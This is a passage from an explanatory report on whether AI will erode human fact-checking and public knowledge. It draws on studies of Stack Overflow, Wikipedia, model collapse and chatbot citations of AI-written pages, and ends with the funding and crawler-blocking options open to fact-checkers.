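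Both figures cover only part of a fact-check. The $1,600 per check in the earlier example also has to cover choosing the claim, contacting people, writing the article, a second person's review and rent. Replacing a few dollars' worth of reading with a few cents' worth of computing would barely change that total. The savings have to come from the hours reporters spend searching, translating and drafting.

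The made-up organisation that depended on Meta for half of its income illustrates what such savings could achieve. Losing all of Meta's money left it with three staff and cut its output from 250 checks a year to about 94. Suppose desk work takes 60% of the time spent on an average check, and phone calls, editing and review take the rest. If AI halves the desk work, each check takes 70% as long as before, and the three staff can produce about 134 a year. If AI does all of the desk work for free, they can produce about 234, still slightly fewer than the 250 before the cut.

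AI could more than make up for a smaller loss of funding. If Meta cut the price it pays by a quarter, the organisation could pay for the equivalent of 6.75 full-time staff, who would normally produce about 211 checks. If AI halved their desk work, they could produce about 301, a fifth more than the organisation published before the cut. So AI could plausibly make up for the cheaper contracts that Meta has offered outside the United States, but probably not for a complete withdrawal.

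The number of checks would also not show a change in what fact-checkers publish. With AI's help, a reporter might finish the burglary check in an hour, but the Manchester check would still have to wait for the council. An organisation that needed to maintain its number of checks would be tempted to publish more like the burglary one, which AI systems could have done without its help.

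## What happened to other shared knowledge that AI learned from?

On Stack Overflow, a website founded in 2008, programmers answer one another's questions for free, and AI has been taking over the easier ones for several years. The site held about 60 million questions and answers by January 2026. AI developers trained early language models on Stack Overflow and on Wikipedia, which volunteers also write. Both sites have long records from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so it is easier to tell new declines from old ones there than in fact-checking.

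Activity on Stack Overflow collapsed after ChatGPT arrived, while editing on Wikipedia mostly followed its earlier trend. Crowd notes have a lot in common with both sites, and fact-checking organisations have much less.

### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Posting on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT's release. Users wrote about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 and 60,000 in 2022, a drop of roughly 7,000 weekly posts each year, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). In the six months after the release, weekly posts fell by another 20,000.

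To estimate ChatGPT's part in this, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, chosen because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at then. If posts fell to 69% of their earlier level on Stack Overflow and to 92% on the comparison sites, Stack Overflow would have lost 25% relative to the others, since 0.69 divided by 0.92 is 0.75.

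By the end of April 2023, the gap was about 25%. It averaged 15% over the six months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5% to 24%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a minimum because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions, and ChatGPT may have drawn users from the comparison sites too.

The method can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow at the time. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, raise this objection and show how easily such comparisons can mislead. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people seek practical information, such as legal or medical advice, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out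 a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts did not increase enough to hide a decline as large as earlier research had reported for Reddit.

They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. For instance, communities for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had been shrinking at about that rate for years.

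This is a good reason to distrust small estimates, but it doesn't explain the fall on Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki measured the drift on Reddit. Trends on Stack Overflow and its four comparison sites were similar through most of 2022, then diverged within about two months of ChatGPT's release. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow and no effect on Reddit communities that discussed overlapping topics. One explanation is that people go to Reddit partly for company, which chatbots replace less well than they replace help with code.

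Stack Overflow kept declining. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend, according to Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. This figure has no comparison group, because programmers almost everywhere could use a capable AI model by then, so it includes the effects of any other problems at Stack Overflow, whose owner laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) treats AI as having sped up the decline, not as its only cause, which seems right.

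### The questions and people that went first

Han and colleagues also studied which questions disappeared. They had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python, the most common programming language on the site, into three levels of difficulty. The last column of the table estimates how many questions at each level remained for every 100 that the old trend would have produced, based on each level's share of questions and the 80% fall.

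| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions left per 100 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | about 1 |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | about 7 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | about 11 |

The last column is rough because the published shares don't add up to exactly 100% and the 80% covers all 30 languages. Advanced questions more than tripled as a share of the total, but their number seems to have fallen too, from about 15 to 11. The true number may be lower than 11, because Python lost more questions than most languages did. This apparent decline complicates Han and colleagues' conclusion that AI has eroded easy knowledge first while complex knowledge persists.

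The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had a large archive, as you would expect if people stopped asking what AI had learned to answer. The size of the shift in difficulty is less certain. Four human judges all agreed on only 124 of the 324 questions they rated, and the complexity of the code in the questions, measured separately, rose only about 5% relative to its trend.

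People who had mainly answered questions also became less active. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for the year after. Habitual answerers initially averaged nearly four answers a week. This fell by about 0.2 as soon as ChatGPT appeared and then kept declining, although askers accepted a larger share of the group's answers.

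Habitual askers posted fewer questions, as expected. The number who wrote any answers also fell, from 7,308 in the year before ChatGPT to 3,413 in the year after, though some would have stopped in any year. Many who had answered only occasionally stopped, which raised the average number of answers among those who remained. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI turned consumers into contributors, although their answers did become more similar to ChatGPT's. Askers also accepted a smaller share of this group's answers than before.

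Some of the remaining answers may not be human work. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers five days after ChatGPT's release because they were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Many sites in the same network announced similar rules. Liu (2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in answers on 170 of those other sites (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*). From the spring of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The largest rise among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words was 7%. For the overused words, the increase was about 29% on the sites where users had edited the fewest answers and zero on those where they had edited the most. Vocabulary can't prove that anyone used AI, but the increase suggests that a count of posts may overstate how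 much of their own knowledge people still contribute.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Researchers who looked for a similar collapse on Wikipedia didn't find one. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared six language editions from places where people could use ChatGPT with six from countries where it was unavailable. It found no general fall in edits or editors in either group during the first year. Page views rose in most of the languages, though on the whole by less where ChatGPT was available.

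Totals could hide losses on particular topics. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked an early ChatGPT model to write its own versions of 2,206 recent, popular Wikipedia articles. Articles that were similar to the model's versions lost views relative to the others. The effect on edits was weaker and mostly not statistically significant. The model's training ended in September 2021, so the articles it couldn't imitate probably included many about later news, which could have drawn more interest for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

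Google's AI summaries provide a cleaner test, because Google introduced them in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions. English visits fell by about 5% relative to both, or roughly 100 million a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, so the estimate depends on the comparison language.

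Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan didn't measure editing, but they cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to contribute, so fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors. That effect would be hard to detect because the number of editors has been falling for most of Wikipedia's history. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 25 years of English Wikipedia in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. They found that since the site's busiest period, around 2007, edits to articles have fallen by about 55% and the number of people making them by about 69%. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT was released.

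Immediately after ChatGPT's release, editing of the pages where volunteers make and discuss policy fell by more than a fifth relative to article editing, but the researchers found no lasting change in the trend. They can't tell whether AI reduced article editing, because article editing was their baseline for everything else. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers decided to block AI-generated content.

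AI has also made Wikipedia more expensive to run, while Google sends it fewer visitors. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported that automated crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic (cited in Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*).

### An AI tool inside Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia has taken a different approach from the English edition. It has long been short of contributors. An editor estimated that it had about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors. In April 2025 a volunteer, with support from the local Wikimedia association, released WikiVault, an AI tool that translates English articles into Korean and keeps their links and citations working. It can also draft short articles from web sources. Editors have to switch it on themselves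 and take responsibility for the result, and a tag marks every edit made with it.

Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors had used WikiVault by February 2026, but their edits with it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27% of all added text. Most of the 55 were experienced. The new articles they created with it were longer than comparable ones and attracted many readers.

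Soon there was more extra text than the volunteers could review. They organised new reviewing efforts and later limited how much anyone could use the tool. The translations also carried over English editors' judgements about what to include and how to present it, and Korean editors changed some of these. Song and colleagues aren't entirely detached, since one of them belongs to the association that supported WikiVault, but they report these problems openly.

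A translated article gives Korean readers something they couldn't easily read before, just as a chatbot gave English speakers access to a Turkish debunk, but the translation adds little to the world's knowledge. A similar tool could help a small fact-checking team publish many more articles in its own language if someone elsewhere had done the original checking and the team had time to review the translations.

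### Did the discussion just move?

The fall in public questions doesn't prove that people are solving fewer problems or thinking less about them. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the fall on Stack Overflow would look the same if the reasoning had moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. They don't think data from any single platform can be enough to determine which has happened.

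This explanation fits the people asking questions better than the people answering them. A programmer who once posted questions publicly can now ask ChatGPT instead. The expert who would have replied isn't in that private chat, so any knowledge they hadn't already written down goes unrecorded. The loss is small if the answer is already in the archive, as it often is for a basic Python question, and much larger if the question is about software released last month.

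Even if people put in as much thought as before, later readers don't benefit from what they can't see. Kallel and El Louadi offer a simple equation for this, based on an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In a slightly simplified form, next year's stock of public knowledge is:

(1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is this year's stock of public knowledge, δ is the share that goes out of date each year, e is the effort people put into solving problems, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock. If the stock is 0.80, δ is 10%, and people's effort adds 0.08, the stock stays at 0.80, because 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.80.

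People add only 0.04 a year if they halve their effort (e), or if they work just as hard but half of the work moves to private chats (which halves λ). In both cases the stock falls to 0.76 after one year and about 0.64 after five, and eventually settles at 0.40. Relocation and erosion are therefore equally bad for someone searching the public web. Both are also slow, because the old archive remains useful for years. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much effort people withdraw when AI improves.

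The move to private conversations could still help some later models, because an AI company with permission to use its customers' conversations can learn what people ask and where its model fails. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this would favour the companies that already have the most users, because competitors can't collect the same data from the open web. Kim and colleagues note that no community examines the answers in private conversations or keeps them in a searchable archive.

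This matters less for programming than it might seem, because a user who runs the suggested code soon finds out whether it works and often tells the chatbot. Someone who asks whether a council has rented offices to the prime minister's staff has no similar test, so they may thank the chatbot for a wrong answer, and a model trained on the exchange could learn the error. Ten thousand private conversations about the Manchester lease would show a developer that people were curious, but they wouldn't contain the council's reply unless somebody had obtained it.

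Some of the new conversations are public. When people ask Grok about a post on X, anyone can read its replies, so later readers and developers could use them. But most of Grok's replies don't name a source, and a verdict without a source is of little use to them.

### How far fact-checking resembles the other two

Stack Overflow declined so quickly partly because its contributors can only answer questions that other people post. Fact-checkers choose most of the claims they check, so if all of Full Fact's readers switched to ChatGPT, its staff could keep checking rumours for as long as funders supported them. The 25% fall in posts and the 80% fall in questions are therefore poor forecasts for the number of fact-checks.

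Wikipedia is a better guide to what happens when an organisation loses readers who weren't paying for its work. Its volunteers have so far kept editing despite a loss of search visits, and a fact-checker with a three-year grant could also carry on with a smaller audience. A site that depends on advertising, as Snopes once did, would lose income as its audience shrank. Wikipedia's experience doesn't help predict the effects of a sudden loss of funding. Volunteers leave one at a time, and others can take over some of their work, whereas a fact-checking organisation can lose half its income when one contract ends.

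The finding that easy questions disappear first probably applies in part to fact-checking, because AI handles claims that public records can settle much better than claims that require a phone call. On Stack Overflow, the mix of questions became harder without anyone planning it, because people posted only what AI couldn't solve. In a newsroom, editors would have to decide to leave the easy claims to AI, which could make it harder to train new staff. Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing the simple problems they used to learn on, and new fact-checkers also need easy claims to learn on. Nobody has yet tested this in fact-checking.

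Crowd notes are more like Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. Their writers are unpaid, many leave within a year, and some want other people to see their work. Requests from users also help volunteers find posts to correct, so if people ask Grok instead of requesting a note, activity could fall much as it did on Stack Overflow. Zhou and Hou's working paper suggests that this has begun. But volunteers were already leaving Community Notes, like Wikipedia, before AI arrived, so a steady decline since then would be weak evidence that AI caused it.

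Korean Wikipedia also resembles Community Notes in that a handful of accounts using AI produce a large share of the new text, and a limited number of people have to review it. But Korean editors start each translation themselves, and they agreed on limits when the reviewing became too much. On X, the company controls the software and sets the limits, so volunteers who wanted fewer AI notes would have to persuade the company.

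## Would less human fact-checking make later models worse?

Like Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, fact-checkers have built up an archive that models can keep using. If every fact-checking organisation closed tomorrow and its articles stayed online, a model trained next year could be as accurate about the rumours of 2024 as today's models are, but it would be less accurate about next year's rumours.

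No published study appears to have shown that a fall in fact-checking made a model worse. The fall is recent and still small, and models have been improving quickly for other reasons, so the effect of a few thousand missing articles would be hard to detect. The argument that models will get worse is therefore based on arithmetic, laboratory experiments and theory. One possible harm is missing coverage, where new claims go unchecked and models have no fact-checks to find. The other is contamination, where AI systems publish verdicts and later systems treat them as evidence.

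### New claims that nobody checks

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's fact-checkers publish 100 checks a year. Each year, half of the existing checks stop being useful because people no longer repeat those claims. Next year's stock of useful checks is:

(1 − d)S + n

Here S is this year's stock, d is the share that loses relevance each year, and n is the number of new checks. The formula has the same form as Kallel and El Louadi's equation for public knowledge. The stock is steady when the number of checks losing relevance equals the number of new ones, which happens at a stock of n ÷ d, or 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 checks.

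If output then drops to 60 checks a year, the stock falls to 160 after one year, 140 after two and 130 after three, and eventually approaches 120. The final fall is 40%, the same as the cut in output, and this is true for any value of d. But d makes a great difference to how soon the fall happens:

| Share losing relevance each year | Stock before the cut | After one year | After three years | Eventually |
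|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 960 (down 4%) | 892 (down 11%) | 600 (down 40%) |
| 50% | 200 | 160 (down 20%) | 130 (down 35%) | 120 (down 40%) |
| 90% | 111 | 71 (down 36%) | 67 (down 40%) | 67 (down 40%) |

The assumption about how quickly checks lose relevance therefore matters most for the next few years, and there is no good measurement of that speed. It must vary a lot between claims. People have repeated the story that Michelle Obama is a man for years, while the one about Katie Hopkins in the Commons may have been forgotten within weeks.

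The total stock of fact-checks also understates the immediate loss. Even if most of the archive is still useful, coverage of new claims falls by the full 40% in the first year, and those are the claims for which human fact-checks are most useful to models.

A missing fact-check does harm only if the model would have gotten the claim wrong without it. In Rothermel and colleagues' test, the best systems were right about 90% of the time with the fact-check hidden. If reading the fact-check would have made them right every time, losing 40% of the checks would lower accuracy by about four percentage points (0.4 × 10) on the claims that fact-checkers used to cover. For claims like the one about the Manchester lease, a system without the council's reply might be right only half the time, in which case the same loss would lower accuracy by 20 points.

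The harm to later models depends heavily on which checks disappear. If editors dropped human checks only for claims that AI can settle from public records, those models would lose very little.

### The first experiments on model collapse

Researchers have studied contamination far more, mostly under the name of model collapse. The best-known experiments are by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation of each short passage, producing an artificial collection as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on this collection, that model wrote a collection for the one after it, and so on.

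The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts real text, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but the models became only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it in every round.

Rare information disappears first. Suppose that one passage in a million explains why some obscure rumour is false, and that each model writes a million passages to train the next. Even if each model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that none of the first model's passages contains the explanation is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance that it is gone after two rounds is about 53%, and later models can't recover it from the artificial text. A correction that exists only on one Turkish website is much more likely to be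 lost this way than the date of a general election.

### What happens when developers keep human text

Developers don't normally throw away their old data before training a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much this matters by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors increased each round when each model's stories replaced the previous collection, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

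They also explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. If new data replace the old, each round adds one unit of error, so ten rounds add ten units. If data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in round i and adds 1/i² units of error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds about 1.65 units, however many rounds there are.

The experiments were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the results show the value of keeping the original data, whether people or models wrote it. In a similar test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can be worse than one trained only on real data. Accumulating data seems to prevent a runaway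 decline, but models may still get somewhat worse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against alarm in "Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think". They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, ranging from any increase in error to the appearance of invented data. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One research team called this collapse, while another took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

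Schaeffer and colleagues then ask which experiments resemble what leading AI companies do. These companies train on growing amounts of data, keep their old human text and filter out poor material. In a simple model of repeated copying, the number of rounds before total collapse rises with the amount and variety of data. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the collapse starting. The researchers therefore predict no catastrophic rise in errors. But they also predict that models will lose some rare information, and write of the kinds of data at risk that "how many and how quickly is unclear".

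Two of the paper's four authors, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the study of children's stories, so the two papers are not independent. The paper's main objection still seems right, because throwing away all human text does not closely match how companies train models.

Filtering is a less convincing defence in fact-checking. A filter can remove spam and garbled sentences, but a wrong verdict may be well written and have plausible links. To reject it, the filter would have to check whether the claim was true. Tracing where text came from may work better. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes networks of models that learn from one another, in which a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as all the information it receives comes from stable sources.

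*It's All Training* (2026) tests something similar in practice. The AI company PleIAs and its academic partners had AI models turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into a large collection of questions, answers and reasoning, with about 100 variations of each passage. A small model trained on this collection scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than similar models trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents from the web. But the project's models did much worse than a comparable Chinese model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attribute to their limited set of sources.

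Developers could likewise turn one fact-check into 100 training examples. That would help a model learn what the fact-check says, but it wouldn't help with a claim that nobody had checked. Similarly, the PleIAs team had to add documents about recent events to their Wikipedia collection.

Experiments on model collapse mostly leave out the problem of missing coverage because the facts in them don't change. Shumailov and colleagues tested every generation of their model against the same Wikipedia text. Keeping old human data can preserve a model's information about a vaccine rumour from 2021, but that data contains nothing about a lease in 2026. The replies to warnings of model collapse are therefore good reasons to doubt that AI text will ruin future models, but they don't address missing coverage.

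### Chatbots that cite AI-written pages

AI verdicts can contaminate a chatbot's answers much sooner through retrieval than through training. If a person publishes an AI verdict in the morning, another chatbot may find it that afternoon.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages and ran the 19,154 they could read through a program that detects AI writing. It classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

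For politics alone, they report 11.1%, but that figure appears to count pages they couldn't read as human-written. If they could read the same proportion of politics pages as of pages overall, the comparable figure would be about 15%. The true share could be higher still, because the detector missed nearly a third of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news.

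One of the sites with the most AI-written pages was factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". The chatbots cited 28 of its pages that the detector classified as AI-generated. There is a warning on the site's homepage that "Accuracy is hard. Consistency is hard. We're working on it." This is the closest measured case to chatbots using AI verdicts as evidence, but 28 pages is less than 1% of the AI-written pages in the study. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't test whether any of the AI-written pages were accurate, so the 16% is not an error rate.

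Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a much larger share, classifying 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-written and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, which attract a lot of marketing material. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. Both researchers work for a marketing firm, Graphite Growth.

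Druck and Smith also simulated what happens when a model reads its own work. In one version, a model answers a question ten times from a set of web pages. Another prompt turns one of the answers into an online article, which replaces one of the original pages, and the model answers the question again. The share of comparison questions on which all ten answers named exactly the same things rose from 3% to 23% after one replacement and to 88% after 20 rounds. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the number of those articles, even after the researchers adjusted for page quality.

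The simulation left out factual questions, because those have one correct answer and the responses should agree, and it included no new human articles. It therefore can't show that false verdicts would spread in this way. It does show that a few AI-written pages can have influence out of proportion to their number, and that the winning answer could differ from one run to the next.

A more direct example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok writes and revises the articles, and readers can only suggest corrections. The news site Storyboard18 reports an estimate that Grokipedia accounts for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. It also reports that Gemini and Copilot have cited Grokipedia thousands of times.

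Those numbers are tiny, but an average over all citations may hide the subjects where Grokipedia matters. The technology site Dataconomy describes a test by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen questions. ChatGPT did not cite it on subjects where journalists had widely reported Grokipedia's errors, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It did cite it on more obscure subjects, including for claims about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. Contamination would probably do the most harm on obscure subjects, since few other pages are likely to contradict a mistake.

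Copied verdicts are also a problem because they look like independent confirmation. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and three websites that are each right 80% of the time agree about it. If they checked it separately, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If two copied the first, it is 80%. A chatbot that counted pages without tracing their sources would greatly overestimate the chance that the copied verdict is right.

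### How sensible choices could leave everyone worse off

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, built a mathematical model of how people's choices could cause this kind of decline. People work in pairs and share the benefits. Each person can do the work, let AI do it, or do nothing, and people tend to copy whoever is doing best. The model has these variables:

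- b is the benefit each partner gets if both do human work.
- c_h is the cost of doing the work yourself, and c_a is the lower cost of using AI.
- a is the benefit each partner gets if both use AI.
- m is how much AI deteriorates as more people use it.

AI starts out as good as human work and gets worse as more people use it, because later models train on more AI output. If x is the share of people using AI, the quality of AI work is a = b − mx, where b is the quality of human work and m is the rate at which AI quality falls as x rises.

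In one of the researchers' examples, b is 4.5, c_h is 2, c_a is 1.5 and m is 2. Without AI, everyone does the work and ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. AI is just as good at first and takes 0.5 less effort, so people start to switch. By the time half of them use it, a has fallen to 3.5, and each AI contribution gives both partners 0.5 less than a human one would. Switching now saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 in quality, so people no longer gain by it.

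But the other partner also loses 0.5, without saving anything. Since half of all partners use AI, the average person ends up with 2.25, which is 10% less than before AI arrived. In general, the loss is x(c_h − c_a). Nobody can do better by being the only one to go back to human work, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

Whether AI does harm depends on two conditions. One is whether people would do the work without AI, which requires b to be more than 2c_h. The other is how badly AI deteriorates:

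| | AI deteriorates a little | AI deteriorates a lot |
|---|---|---|
| People would do the work anyway | Everyone uses AI, and welfare rises only if c_h − c_a is more than m | Some people use AI and others work, and welfare always falls |
| Nobody would do the work without AI | Everyone uses AI, and welfare rises | Some people use AI and others do nothing, but welfare rises |

For work that people would do anyway, "a lot" means m is more than 2(c_h − c_a), as it is in the illustration. Baumann and colleagues prove that the loss in that case occurs even if AI doesn't get worse in a straight line. They also warn that someone who gets used to asking AI for trivial things may go on to use it for work where it makes everyone worse off.

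### Does this describe fact-checking?

Baumann and colleagues list AI-assisted journalism among the tasks where welfare always falls. They also regard a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign of harm. By that reasoning, X's mixture of human and AI notes would be a sign of harm too, although X's engineers call the two complementary. But the paper is purely theoretical, and several of its assumptions fit fact-checking poorly.

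It assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it. So far, AI verification has improved while its use has grown, and the newest systems did far better than GPT-4o in Rothermel and colleagues' test. Contamination could still be slowing this improvement, but nobody has measured m for fact-checking, and it may be close to zero.

The model also includes no outside test of quality. If a chatbot says Katie Hopkins spoke in the Commons, Hansard can show that the claim is false, whatever other chatbots have written. A developer can use such records to correct a chatbot or reject bad training data. So m may be small for claims that public records can settle and larger for claims that someone has to ask about, like the one about the Manchester lease.

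Most people who ask chatbots about rumours are not professional fact-checkers, either. Many would otherwise have done no checking, so they belong in the bottom row of the table, where AI raises welfare. Fact-checkers belong in the top row, but only because someone pays them. A policy change at Meta could end their work even if AI never got any worse.

Kallel and El Louadi discuss a model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar that makes a similar prediction for a different reason. In the model, better AI reduces people's incentive to work problems out, so they add less to the public knowledge that AI depends on, and AI becomes less reliable. Collapse follows only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi point out that professional norms or institutional duties can sustain effort. Salaried fact-checkers have both, so AI should reduce their output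 less than it reduces volunteers' output, unless funders cut their funding in response to AI.

In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) explains why buyers might stop inspecting the fact-checks they pay for. Suppose a careful fact-check is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a careless AI-written one is worth $400. In Cao's model, inspecting a fact-check is worthwhile if the chance of telling the two apart, multiplied by the $1,600 difference, is more than the cost of inspection. If inspection costs $300 and works half the time, it is worth $800, so the buyer inspects. If AI gets better at imitating careful work and inspection works only a tenth of the time, it is worth $160, so the buyer stops inspecting.

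The buyer then pays the same price for every check. If half of the checks are careful, that price is about $1,200. A fact-checker who spends $1,600 on each check loses money at that price, and as careful fact-checkers leave, the price falls further. Cao argues that models would then have more AI output and a smaller amount of careful human work to train on, which would increase the risk of model collapse.

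A platform can avoid some of this by buying from organisations it already trusts. The International Fact-Checking Network's accreditation lets a buyer judge an organisation's methods without inspecting every article. Cao's argument therefore applies better to anonymous websites competing for advertising than to fact-checkers with long contracts.

### Why a decline could go unnoticed

Researchers often test the accuracy of AI verification against published fact-checks, as Rothermel and colleagues did. If some fact-checking organisations closed, the claims they would have checked would be missing from these tests. AI systems might then get worse at checking those claims while their test scores stayed the same.

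Less human fact-checking could even raise models' test scores. Suppose a test has 80 easy claims, of which a model gets 95% right, and 20 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. Its score is 86%. If fact-checkers stop publishing checks of hard claims and the test is left with only easy ones, the same model scores 95% without having improved.

To detect a decline, researchers would have to collect claims without relying on what fact-checkers published. They could sample rumours in languages where fact-checking organisations had closed and in languages where they hadn't, then compare how accuracy changed across successive models in each group. Somebody would still have to establish the right answers, which for some rumours would mean phoning a council.

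## Who could pay for the checking that models use?

When a fact-checker phones a council and a chatbot later repeats the council's answer, the AI company usually pays nothing towards the call. Few fact-checkers can demand payment. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, 96.4% of organisations had no paywall on any fact-check. 62.8% did not block AI crawlers, 14.6% did, and 22.6% weren't sure. Only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company, down from 5% a year earlier.

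The 2.9% represents four of the 137 organisations that answered, compared with about seven in 2024. Such a small drop could come from a change in who replied, but there is no sign that fact-checkers are benefiting from the boom in licensing deals among news publishers. About 36% allow open distribution of their work, 31% have no formal policy, and 25% require permission or compensation. About 34 organisations are in that last group, but only 20 of those surveyed block AI crawlers, so at least 14 have a rule that they aren't knowingly enforcing against AI companies.

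### Whether to block AI crawlers

To charge AI companies for their content, publishers have to be able to block those that won't pay. Reuters and Time now admit only approved bots, and executives think the extra difficulty has helped push AI companies towards licensing talks, according to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. The network company Cloudflare makes a similar argument in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, though it sells tools for blocking bots.

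Blocking AI crawlers conflicts with a fact-checker's reason for publishing, because people who ask a chatbot about a rumour are the people a correction should reach. Sites that spread rumours seldom keep crawlers out. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined robots.txt, the file in which websites give instructions to bots. Of the reputable news sites with such a file, 60% refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. More than half of the reputable sites refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did, so obeying these instructions raises the proportion of misinformation sites among those available for training.

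Blocking AI companies also gives a fact-checker the most bargaining power when it would do the most harm. An AI company can do without any one of six newsrooms that have debunked the same rumour. But if only Full Fact has the council's reply about the Manchester lease, blocking keeps that reply from both the company and the people who ask its chatbot about the lease.

Blocking AI crawlers probably costs little. News publishers that did so lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. Reuters says it lost none. For the made-up organisation that raised $20,000 a year from donors who found its website, a 7% loss would cost $1,400 a year, less than the price of one check.

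But blocking may not work. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt. The figure comes from TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge bots and so has an interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. A fact-checker could compromise by blocking training crawlers and admitting search crawlers. It would stay visible to users, but it would give away the new material that AI companies can't get from an old archive.

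### The options compared

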